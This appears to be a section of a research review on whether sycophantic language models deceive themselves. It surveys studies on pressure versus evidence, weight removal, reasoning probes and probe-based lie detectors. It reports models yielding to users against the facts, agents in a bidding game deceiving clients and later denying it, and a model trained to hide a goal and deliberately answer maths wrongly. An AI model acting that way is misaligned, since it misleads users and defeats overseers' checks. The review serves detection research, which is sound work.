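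Shapira and colleagues also collected data relevant to the second row of the table, though for a different purpose. In some prompts, the user expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." A wish is not evidence that B is right, so a model that was merely updating should ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as it gave in to the researchers' standard expressions of belief or doubt (57.4%). Qwen2.5-7B gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time and to the standard expressions 51.3%.

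Yielding to wishes was also easier to prevent. With a system prompt to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether users' claims were correct, Llama's rate of yielding fell to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for standard remarks. Qwen's rates fell to 41.8% and 48.3%, respectively. This is fairly good evidence that these two models do more than update on claims. It is weaker evidence that they desire approval, because they may have read "Please let it be B" as a request and done what the user asked.

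A training experiment would test the habit explanation better. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for agreeing with users and the other for agreeing with a named encyclopedia. If approval training creates a habit that doesn't depend on who the audience is, the first copy should defer to users more than the second, even when only a grader will see the answer.

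### Models that yield less also learn less

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models followed users with how often they followed credible sources. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source suggested the correct one. The rates therefore include useful corrections as well as harmful changes.

| Model | Followed users | Followed credible sources |
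|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it isn't more discerning. It ignores good sources more often, and a credible source multiplied its odds of accepting a suggestion by about 1.4, compared with about 14 for Sonnet.

Opus might just hold its initial answers more firmly, so the researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that mentioned only the user, and in open models they also steered the activations. Measures that made a model follow users less usually made it follow credible sources less too. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. A general readiness to accept claims would explain this pattern, although an instruction to resist users might also make a model more stubborn in general.

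### Removing 1,000 weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the model, Shapira and colleagues removed weights (individual learned parameters) that supported sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they selected the weights in three steps:

1. **Score each weight for sycophancy.** They collected 512 sycophantic answers, half after the user suggested a wrong option and half after the user only expressed doubt. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by roughly −w × ∂ℓ/∂w. A weight's score is the average of this quantity over the 512 answers, so a high score means that removing the weight should make sycophantic answers less likely.
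2. **Protect weights that other tasks need.** They estimated how much removing each weight would change 512 ordinary answers, in either direction. The most important 0.005% of weights in each weight matrix were off limits.
3. **Remove the highest scorers.** They ranked the remaining weights within each matrix, took the 1,000 with the highest ranks across the model and set them all to zero.

For example, if w is 0.5 and ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.02, removing the weight should raise ℓ by 0.01, making the sycophantic answer about 1% less likely. This estimate is for one weight at a time, so the researchers had to run the altered model to measure the combined effect.

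The 1,000 weights were about one in ten million of those eligible. On new questions, removing them lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing.

The altered models also learned less from credible sources, though the researchers had not used such sources to choose the weights. In Llama, a reliable source that gave the correct answer raised its log-odds by 6.14 before the removal and by 2.86 after it. The effect of a reliable source that gave a wrong answer fell from 6.49 to 3.88, so Llama lost a larger share of its useful updating than of its harmful updating. Qwen lost a larger share of its harmful updating. Both models could still learn made-up category labels from examples in the prompt, so the removal did not damage in-context learning in general.

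Next, the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources.

| Two selections compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Sycophancy, rerun with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy and recalling facts | 1.0% | 0.7% |

About a third of the weights selected for sycophancy were also selected for updating on reliable sources. Two selections for sycophancy share only 70% to 85% of their weights, so this overlap is a little under half of what it would be if both behaviors used the same weights. The remaining weights might include some that are specific to users, or they might reflect differences in wording.

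The experiment makes a wholly separate mechanism for pleasing users unlikely, but it doesn't favour innocent updating over Mele's account. Mele holds that desires work by biasing how people handle evidence, so damaging that process should weaken motivated bias as well as honest updating. If the parents of the accused spy lost the ability to weigh testimony, they would be less swayed both by friends who vouched for their son and by witnesses who incriminated him.

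The shared weights may also do something simpler than weighing evidence, such as carrying the suggested option to the answer. Removing them cut Llama's response to suggested answers by 35% to 53%, but its response to bare doubts by only 11% to 17%. Chen and colleagues also found that pushback without an alternative acts through largely different heads in the same model. In Qwen, the removal weakened responses to doubts about as much as responses to suggestions, so this explanation doesn't fit both models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that an outside answer enters as one candidate among others and influences the model's answer only late. It found that evidence from checking the outside answer made a difference in some models but not others.

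Researchers could vary the removal experiment to look for weights specific to deferring to users. They could add updating from reliable sources to the behaviours they protect, and see whether they can still find weights whose removal reduces deference. If so, those weights would be good places to look for a motive.

### Other evidence on shared mechanisms

Ma and colleagues found even more overlap when they ranked components by their contribution to each behaviour. Depending on the model, between 26 and 35 of the top 50 attention heads for giving in to pressure were also in the top 50 for accepting evidence. But they compared both behaviours with a first answer that had no follow-up message, so a head that responds to any follow-up could appear in both lists. Their training results show that a model can learn to yield less without using evidence less. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure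 on questions about obscure people and things cut its yielding by 41.9 percentage points and improved its use of evidence by about 10. On fact-checking questions, the same kind of training cut yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced the use of evidence by about 50.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreeing with false claims and with true claims were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical), but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Adding the false-agreement direction to the activations increased false agreement with little effect on true agreement. If the model had accepted the user's claim, we would expect the two kinds of agreement to look more alike. However, the model produced few of these sycophantic replies itself, so the separation may not hold for replies it generates.

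### Varying evidence and pressure separately

A user's claim may be evidence, but it is also a source of pressure. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two in 36 scenarios. In one, the model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a new laboratory result showing a bacterial infection, and the pressure is a clinic director who says the patient should get antibiotics today. Each scenario has four versions, with evidence only, pressure only, both or neither. Neutral messages replace whatever is missing, so the prompts have similar structures.

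The effect of evidence is the average change in the answer when evidence is added, taken over the versions with and without pressure. The effect of pressure is calculated the same way. When models chose between opposing a conclusion, supporting it and being uncertain, Guo and Cui scored each effect from −1 to 1, with positive numbers meaning movement in the intended direction. Both models responded more to evidence than to pressure. For Qwen3-8B, the effect of evidence was 0.35 and the effect of pressure was 0.12. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of evidence was 0.20 and the effect of pressure was 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

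When Qwen had to recommend an action instead, evidence scored −0.04 and pressure 0.18. These scores don't establish that Qwen judges by the facts and then does what the director wants, because in another run on the same scenarios, evidence had the larger effect on actions too. Qwen may have handled the action scale badly in the first run, where evidence against the conclusion tended to shift its recommendations in the wrong direction.

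It is hard to pressure a model without also giving it evidence. A clinic director, for example, probably knows something about antibiotics. For the planet question, researchers could use a misleading table of orbital periods as the evidence and "I'd love it to be Venus" as the pressure. They could also have the user wish for Earth instead, to check that the answer follows the wish. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model's private evidence and other people's evidence exactly cancel out, so any consistent preference for other people's evidence suggests social influence. The models showed such a preference only in a legal task with high uncertainty.

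Separating the causes of a changed answer still doesn't show whether the model has changed its view. Guo and Cui demonstrate this with simulated answers. Leaving out random noise, their model is

judgment = z + αe + γs

answer = judgment + λs

Here z is the starting view, e is the shift that the evidence calls for and s is the direction of the pressure. The numbers α, γ and λ measure how much evidence the model takes up, how far pressure changes its judgment and how far pressure changes only what it says. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

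answer = z + αe + (γ + λ)s

A model's answers show only the sum of γ, the effect of pressure on its judgment, and λ, the direct effect of pressure on what it says. One simulated model has γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, and another has γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, so pressure shifts both models' answers by 0.9. The first is a candidate for self-deception because pressure mostly changes its judgment, while the second is closer to a liar because pressure mostly changes what it says. Researchers can't tell them apart without measuring the judgment before it becomes an answer.

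### Looking for the view behind the answer

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for a trace of that judgment. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model normally has to identify Spain first. Once the model had answered correctly, scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou then looked for "Spain" in the activations just before the model answered again. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that accounts for how each layer typically affects the output.

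When models gave in, the unstated country or city often remained among the lens's top 100 tokens. It appeared there more often than an unrelated place by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid the model's first answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four, so the models could work out the intermediate step from the question alone.

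Strengthening the missing step brought back the correct answer up to 41% of the time in the smaller Qwen model and 19% in the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when an unrelated place was strengthened instead. Strengthening the missing step had almost no effect in Gemma or Llama. So the two Qwen models still had usable information favouring the correct answer while they gave the wrong one. This fits truth as competitor, but it could also fit lying.

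Finding the premise "Spain" in a model doesn't establish lying, because the model might keep the premise and still accept its peers' answer without noticing the conflict. Ni and Zou also show that the premise's absence wouldn't establish sincerity. When a coordinator told the models to state a wrong answer whatever they believed, the trace of the premise fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 4 in the others. A model told what to say may never work out the truth, so even the overlap Pandey found between sycophancy and instructed lying needn't mean that a sycophantic model is hiding a view. The same caution applies to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), where the Jacobian lens showed no sign that models regarded false facts in their instructions as false.

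### Whether a trained bias is a motivated one

Suppose training on human approval has left a model biased towards users' claims, and nothing like a desire is active when it answers. For self-deception, Mele requires a person to treat data in a motivationally biased way. A motive helped produce this model's bias, but it belonged to the people who preferred agreeable replies. If someone's teachers had praised them for optimism until they automatically overrated good news, we would hesitate to call a particular belief of theirs motivated unless they also wanted it to be true.

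Mele's point about the costs of error makes the comparison closer. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false and r the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

p > a / (a + r)

If rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, the threshold for accepting a claim is a 50% probability that it is true. If rejecting a true claim is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. The parents have a low threshold for believing that their son is innocent. Training that penalises disagreement more heavily than misplaced agreement could also give a model a low threshold, even though the model no longer represents the penalties that produced it.

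Researchers can distinguish an active motive from a fixed habit by changing the consequences of agreeing at the time the model answers. A motive should then change how much evidence the model requires before it agrees, while a habit should not. The audience test did this, and its result suggests a habit in those four models. GPT-5.1's response to the performance review suggests an active motive, although it involved an invented preference about fruit.

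A fixed bias of this kind would probably be closer to one of Mele's cold biases than to motivated bias. Training on approval may not have created most of it, since base models also follow false claims in their prompts.

Researchers would need more specific internal evidence to show a motive than to show bias. They would need to find a state that represents what the model stands to gain from agreeing with a user, and show that it varies separately from how likely the user's claim is to be true. Strengthening that state should make the model interpret the same evidence as more favourable to the claim. Removing it should make the model give a user's word the same weight as that of an equally reliable stranger, while still taking textbooks into account.

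Bito and colleagues measured how Llama-3.1-70B's activations changed when the ballot was named instead of secret, and when the other voters had seen the room where the fruit would go. Up to about layer 25, the two changes pointed in different directions, which might mean that the model represents social pressure and useful information differently. But the two comparisons used different sentences in different parts of the prompt, which could produce the same result. To rule that out, researchers could test whether the named-ballot direction still appears when new wording describes the same social consequences. They could also test whether removing that direction stops the model from conforming when the ballot is named, but not from trusting voters who have seen the room.

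## Tracking the answer while the model reasons

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and everything they write becomes input for what they write next, so pressure has more time to affect the answer. The model might settle on the user's answer before it starts writing and then argue for it, or it might start undecided and drift towards that answer through a series of slanted sentences.

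People can form a belief before they look at the evidence or while they weigh it. The parents of the accused spy could be sure of his innocence before they open the case file and read it only to find support. Or they could start with an open mind and give him the benefit of the doubt on every page until they are convinced. The second case is closer to what Mele describes, because he requires the biased treatment of evidence to cause the false belief. Arguments that come after the belief can only help sustain it.

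The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which of these happened. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews evidence that such reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact and leaves out what caused it. It describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct figure, 13, without mentioning the change.

### Predicting the switch before the reasoning starts

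Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four benchmarks, covering exam subjects, school science, common sense and algebra. The researchers asked each question without a hint, then once for every option with a hint that pointed to it. They used three kinds of hint:

- a sentence saying that an expert favours the option
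- a planted earlier reply in which the model itself gives the option
- a tag in the prompt that labels the option as the correct choice

Planted replies changed the most answers and tags the fewest. The researchers sorted the responses by comparing each model's answers with and without the hint. If the hint points to Venus, their categories are:

| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
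|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Mercury | Venus |
| Resistant | Mercury | Mercury |
| Aligned | Venus | Venus |

"Motivated" means only that the hint changed the answer. It doesn't imply a wish to please, since there is no one to please when the hint is a tag in the prompt. Some motivated answers also aren't sycophantic, because the hints pointed to every option, including the correct one, and a model could follow a hint from a wrong answer to the right one.

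Mirtaheri and Belkin set aside reasoning that mentioned the expert or the tag, then trained probes on the residual stream just before the reasoning began. These probes separated motivated cases from all other cases with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, benchmark and hint.

They also compared their probes with a monitor, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. This task included only motivated and aligned cases, since the answer makes it obvious when a model has resisted. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor, which had read all of it. Probes applied at the end did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The comparison favoured the probes, though, because they had been trained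 on labelled examples of the same kinds of hint and the monitor had not.

A probe could score this well just by detecting which questions leave a model open to persuasion, so the score doesn't show that the models had chosen their answers before they began to reason. Suppose a model sees each four-option question four times, with a hint toward a different option each time. On half the questions it resists every hint that contradicts its own answer, and on the other half it follows every hint. Each question in the first half then produces one aligned case and three resistant ones, while each question in the second half produces one aligned case and three motivated ones.

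A probe that could only distinguish soft questions from firm ones would give every motivated case a high score. Of every five other cases, four would come from firm questions and get a low score, and one would tie with the motivated cases. The AUROC would be 4/5 + ½ × 1/5 = 0.9. On the monitor's task, half of the aligned cases would tie, so the AUROC would be 1/2 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.75. The published range of 0.65 to 0.82 therefore doesn't require the model to have chosen an answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some support for this reading, since it found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the model's initial belief was weak.

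### The hinted answer during the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint pointed to, at successive points in the reasoning. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the accuracy of the probes at layer 20 started at 0.99, fell to near chance (0.25) in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

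The high starting figure is unsurprising, because the prompt has just named the option. The hint may still have mattered during the dip, because attention heads can bring information from the prompt to any later position without the activations in between holding a copy. The rise at the end is harder to explain. In motivated and aligned cases, the hinted option is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe for one would detect the other. But Mirtaheri and Belkin report that they could also recover the hint at the end when the model had rejected it.

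The model may compare its conclusion with the hint before answering, or the hint may influence the answer once more at the end. Researchers could find out by stopping the attention heads from reading the hint during the last few sentences only. If motivated answers then reverted to the original ones, the late return to the hint would be partly responsible for the motivated answers.

### Sentences that commit the model to agreement

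*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) looks for the point in the reasoning where a model gives in to the user. The study covers four open reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user talked about a worry or a personal experience for a few turns, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts without pressure. This removes nearly all pure guesses, but the model could still have been wrong four times in ten, so some of the "sycophantic" answers may be ordinary mistakes.

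To measure the effect of a sentence, Duszenko cut the reasoning off just before it and had the model finish 20 times, then did the same just after it. The sentence's importance is

share of correct endings before it − share of correct endings after it.

If 16 of the 20 endings are correct before the sentence and 5 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

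In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are most common where tectonic plates meet. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. Duszenko measured how likely the model was to give each answer if it had to stop reasoning after a given sentence. At first, the correct answer was about 220 times as likely as the user's (a log ratio of 5.4). After the model wrote that it was leaning towards tidal waves given what had happened to the village, the user's answer became 11 times as likely as the correct one (−2.4).

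That sentence was clearly a turning point, but "commits" may be too strong. In the next sentence, the model wrote that earthquakes and volcanoes were definitely related to plate boundaries, and the log ratio rose by 2.4, which put the two answers level again.

The number of anchors raises a similar doubt. The share of correct endings can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so a piece of reasoning can contain at most two falls of 50 points unless the share recovers in between. Yet Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors for the Llama-based model, which gave in to the user in only 101 of 509 conversations. Either the share rose and fell many times within a single answer, or Duszenko counted anchors using a looser criterion than the definition.

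Duszenko then trained linear probes to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing scores 50%, was between 74% and 85%. Some of this accuracy may come from the sentences' wording. With a looser threshold for anchors, the probe scored 15 points higher than a text-only classifier in the Llama-based model, about the same in the two Qwen-based models, and 9 points lower in Falcon-H1R. The probes could also have relied on features of particular conversations if sentences from the same conversation appeared in both the training and test sets.

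The probes' balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and between 73% and 78% at the anchors. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. It seems to develop early, since in the Llama-based model the anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning.

### Early prediction and gradual emergence

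The two studies appear to conflict, because Mirtaheri and Belkin can predict from the prompt which answers will change, while Duszenko describes the accuracy at the prompt as close to chance. Much of the conflict comes from the different measures. Suppose that a probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, and that the cut-off lies halfway between them. Then

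balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. On this assumption, balanced accuracies of 55% to 68% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.75, which overlap with Mirtaheri and Belkin's range of 0.65 to 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used nonlinear probes, which usually did better than linear ones before the reasoning began.

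Both studies therefore find a moderate signal in the prompt, and Duszenko finds that it gets stronger. We would expect this if the prompt influenced the model's susceptibility without fixing its answer. Similarly, someone who knew the parents well could make a good guess, before they opened the case file, about what they would conclude from it.

Even a very accurate early prediction doesn't show that the answer is final. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied yes-or-no questions with no user pressure. Their probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, the AUROC was at least 0.988 in all five models. Yet every model changed more than half of its answers on that task when the researchers replaced its reasoning with faulty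 reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that decoding an answer early doesn't show that the model already prefers it, or that the preference would survive further reasoning.

When an answer settles also varies with the task. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, models could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right.

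In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model's answer as it reasons. They told a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that a professor favoured a wrong option, and collected 40 examples of reasoning that reached this option without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each example into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's option, and the rate usually rose gradually. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as biased but genuine reasoning.

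This shows that the bias is spread through the text, but not that the model was undecided while writing. A model that had already settled on its answer could also build the case for it gradually.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested more directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They took image questions where a model had agreed with a user's false claim, left the claim in the prompt, and replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. On mathematics problems, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct. If the answer had been fixed before the reasoning began, replacing the reasoning should have changed little. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, which need less step-by-step reasoning, only 31.4% became correct.

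The model may have made some of the corrections by copying the correct answer, if the restored reasoning stated it. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that models tend to follow an explicit answer in reasoning they are given. Still, the difference between the two tasks suggests that reasoning matters more when the model needs it to find the answer, which it probably doesn't for the planet question.

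Models can also argue for a conclusion that researchers impose on them. When Cox and colleagues steered a model's activations towards the wrong answer, the model sometimes invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar rationalisations when they steered models' decisions about whether to use a tool. However, Cox and colleagues kept steering throughout the reasoning, so their result doesn't show that an early decision alone would be enough.

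### Agents that deny their own deceptions

Researchers might also ask a model whether it has deceived anyone. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts. An agent's private profile might show that it needed 21 days for a job with a 14-day deadline, but the client saw only what the agent claimed. After a bidding session, each agent reviewed the results and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers then compared each agent's assessment of its own honesty with that of GPT-4o, an auditor that could see the profiles.

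Agents that had revised their strategies freely, or with encouragement to be honest, acknowledged every deception the auditor found (a recall of 1.00). When the researchers encouraged deception, recall fell to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max. Ying, Dai and colleagues interpret the missing admissions as rationalisation and self-deception.

An agent that denies a deception may believe its own claim, but it may also be lying again or using a narrower definition of deception. Agents encouraged to deceive were told to win "at all costs", which could easily have affected how they later described their conduct. Some agents that admitted misleading the client called it bluffing or a strategic necessity, and an agent that considers bluffing fair play might leave it out of a list of deceptions. Perfect recall isn't good evidence of self-knowledge either, since an agent that confessed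 every time would also score 1.00.

An internal measurement wouldn't depend on whether the agent admitted the deception. It could also show the agent's state while it was making the false claim, whereas a later self-assessment comes from a new internal state, as Shkolnikov pointed out. A probe could test whether the activations still marked 21 days as the true figure when the agent wrote "14 days". It would need checks to rule out that it was just detecting a number copied from the profile. If the signal was equally strong for the deceptions that agents admitted and the ones they denied, the denials would look more like lying or relabelling than self-deception.

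### Whether the truth shapes the reasoning

Written reasoning offers a new way to test whether the truth guides a model's self-deception. If it does, the correct answer would have to remain decodable throughout the reasoning and affect which arguments the model leaves out. For example, if a user says the textbook answer to the planet question is wrong but doesn't suggest another, the model could mention that Mercury is nearest the Sun, that Venus is the hottest planet or that Mars is small. A model guided by the truth should tend to leave out the fact about Mercury, because it would give the answer away. Removing the truth signal should bring that fact back, and changing the signal to mark Mars as correct should make the model leave out facts that favour Mars instead.

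If the truth is a competitor, removing the signal should make the model mention Mercury's position less often. A model that hasn't retrieved the truth may also fail to mention Mercury's position, but probes should then find no signal of the truth. Researchers could count the arguments for each planet, much as Liberman and Chaiken counted the weaknesses that coffee drinkers found in medical reports. They would have to apply the probes before the reasoning mentions Mercury's position, because after that the text would reveal the answer.

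Neither Mirtaheri and Belkin nor Duszenko ran such a test. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes tracked the hinted option and whether the model would follow it, but not the correct answer. Duszenko tracked the correct answer from sentence to sentence, but only by measuring how likely the model was to give it relative to the user's answer. That ratio would fall whether the model was using the truth to avoid the correct answer, had given more weight to something else, or was no longer retrieving the truth.

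Duszenko suggests that agreeing requires a model to suppress what it knows. The evidence is that probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences better than they distinguished correct anchors from neutral sentences, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. But no experiment in the study altered the model's knowledge to test its effect. The hints and suggestions in both studies also named an answer, so the models could follow them without using any knowledge of the correct answer.

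Macar and colleagues come closest to measuring what a model leaves out. Their model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint giving a professor's answer. The word often introduces a second look at an argument, so fewer uses would mean fewer objections to the professor's answer. But the hint may have made the model more confident, whether or not the answer was right. Repeating the count with hints towards the correct answer would help test this, because an equal drop would suggest that the omissions didn't depend on whether the hinted answer was correct.

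Some evidence also suggests that models don't need to leave out inconvenient facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents containing false claims and examined cases where a model accepted a claim under one prompt but rejected it under another. The explanations for these opposite answers were 96% as similar as explanations for matching answers. For example, one model described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught the guitar, but accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once. However, models under pressure from a user may behave differently, and a measure of overall similarity would barely change if an explanation left out one decisive fact.

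## Detecting self-deception under each pattern

A company that wants to catch sycophantic answers in everyday use usually doesn't know which answers are correct. It can try to read the correct answer from the model's activations and check whether the model gave it. This can work if the truth guides the model's false answer or competes with it, because the activations then contain the correct answer even though the model gives another. If pressure has stopped the model from retrieving the truth, the activations don't contain a correct answer for comparison, and the company has to look for the effect of the pressure instead.

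| Detector | Access needed | Truth as guide | Truth as competitor | Truth not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the truth signal with the answer | Activations | Can work | Can work | Finds nothing |
| Read the pressure signal | Activations | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Compare with an answer given without pressure | Prompts only | Can work | Can work | Can work |

All three detectors find candidates for self-deception. They can also flag lies, and the last two can flag ordinary updating.

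### Comparing the truth signal with the answer

For four-option questions, the procedure is:

1. Train a probe to read the correct answer, using honest and sycophantic answers and including users who are right.
2. Run it on new honest answers. For each one, record how far the probe's score for any other option exceeds its score for the option the model chose. Set the threshold at the margin that only 5% of these answers exceed.
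3. Run the probe on each answer in everyday use, just before the model gives its letter, and flag the answer if the margin exceeds the threshold.

The probe can read several layers in case the truth is harder to detect by the last one, but each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm. The threshold should therefore apply to the largest margin across all the layers it reads.

This detector requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It also needs a probe that works on new kinds of conversation. Pandey's probes scored between 0.61 and 0.85 when moved from sycophancy to plain statements, below the roughly 0.9 that Pandey thinks a working monitor would need. Even a perfect probe would detect only what the model represents as correct, so it wouldn't flag an honest mistake, and it couldn't distinguish a guide from a competitor either.

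### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are sycophantic. The detector catches 80% of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500. It then raises 400 correct flags and 475 false ones, so 46% of its 875 flags are right.

Now suppose that half of the 500 sycophantic answers leave no truth signal. The detector can flag these 250 only at its false-alarm rate, which adds about 13 flags to the 200 from the other half. It then catches about 213 of the 500, and 31% of its flags are correct.

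| Sycophantic answers with no truth signal | Caught | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 500 | 875 | 46% |
| Half | 213 of 500 | 688 | 31% |
| All | 25 of 500 | 500 | 5% |

In the last row, the detector does no better than choosing answers at random. In general, if m is the share of sycophantic answers with no truth signal, the share it catches is

0.80(1 − m) + 0.05m = 0.80 − 0.75m.

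Developers could easily miss this problem. If they tested the detector only on models they had told to lie about facts in the prompt, m would be close to zero, and they would expect to catch 80% of sycophantic answers when the true figure might be 43%. A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the flags correct, but it wouldn't catch the cases the detector misses.

### Probes that catch unspoken lies

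The 80% and 5% are realistic for some lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. In nearly all of the conversations, a reader can tell from the text or common knowledge whether the final reply is false, for example because the assistant misreports what a tool just returned. Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

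Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers across the last user message and reply. When the probe reads the answer to a follow-up question, the researchers can supply "Yes" and then "No" and subtract one score from the other. This removes anything that raises the score regardless of the answer.

The researchers then studied falsehoods that a reader couldn't spot from the text. In the test closest to sycophancy, they asked a model an exam question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a note saying the answer key marked a particular option as correct. In the honest cases, the note gave the model's usual answer. In the deceptive cases, it gave a different option and the model switched to it. They used only replies that didn't mention the answer key.

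Finally, they deleted any written reasoning, asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and supplied the answer "Yes", which is true in the honest cases and false in the deceptive ones. They set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest conversations held back from the training set. In seven of nine models, the axial probe flagged between 53% and 97% of the false answers and at most 7% of the true ones. In the other two, the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, it flagged at least 20% of the true answers. The simplest probes, which read only the final token, flagged at most 42% of the false answers in any model.

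The probes also separated false from truthful replies to politically sensitive questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. That test was easier than everyday use would be, because the researchers kept only the clearest cases and discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

### Whether this carries over when the truth is absent

In the answer-key test, the models mentioned the key in their reasoning but not in their replies. The reasoning of the Nemotron and Kimi models mentioned it in at least 98% of the deceptive cases. This doesn't prove that the models still favoured their original answers, but one published example comes close to showing it. A Qwen model wrote that its usual choice was "a very strong candidate" for the real answer, then argued for the other option because the key said so. The example seems to fit the "truth as competitor" pattern, though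 the model may simply have been following an instruction. Detecting self-deception in this test is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on answers for which the model never retrieved the truth.

The follow-up question also changes what the probe has to detect, because it is about whether the note influenced the answer. A model could report this correctly even after sincerely changing its mind, just as the parents of the accused spy might be convinced of his innocence and still admit that they would have judged a stranger differently. The question also gives the model another chance to retrieve the truth, so a probe that reads the model's state at that point might catch some cases that a probe at the original answer would miss. However, the misleading remark is still in the conversation and could block retrieval again.

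Researchers could sort sycophantic answers by whether a probe finds the correct option just before the model answers, then report how many the follow-up method catches in each group.

The nearest existing evidence comes from eight versions of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of them, but at a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the false denials. It did worst on a version that deliberately answers mathematics questions wrongly in English, where its AUROC was 0.63 and it caught 5% of the denials. When the conversation already contained one of the model's deliberately wrong answers, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

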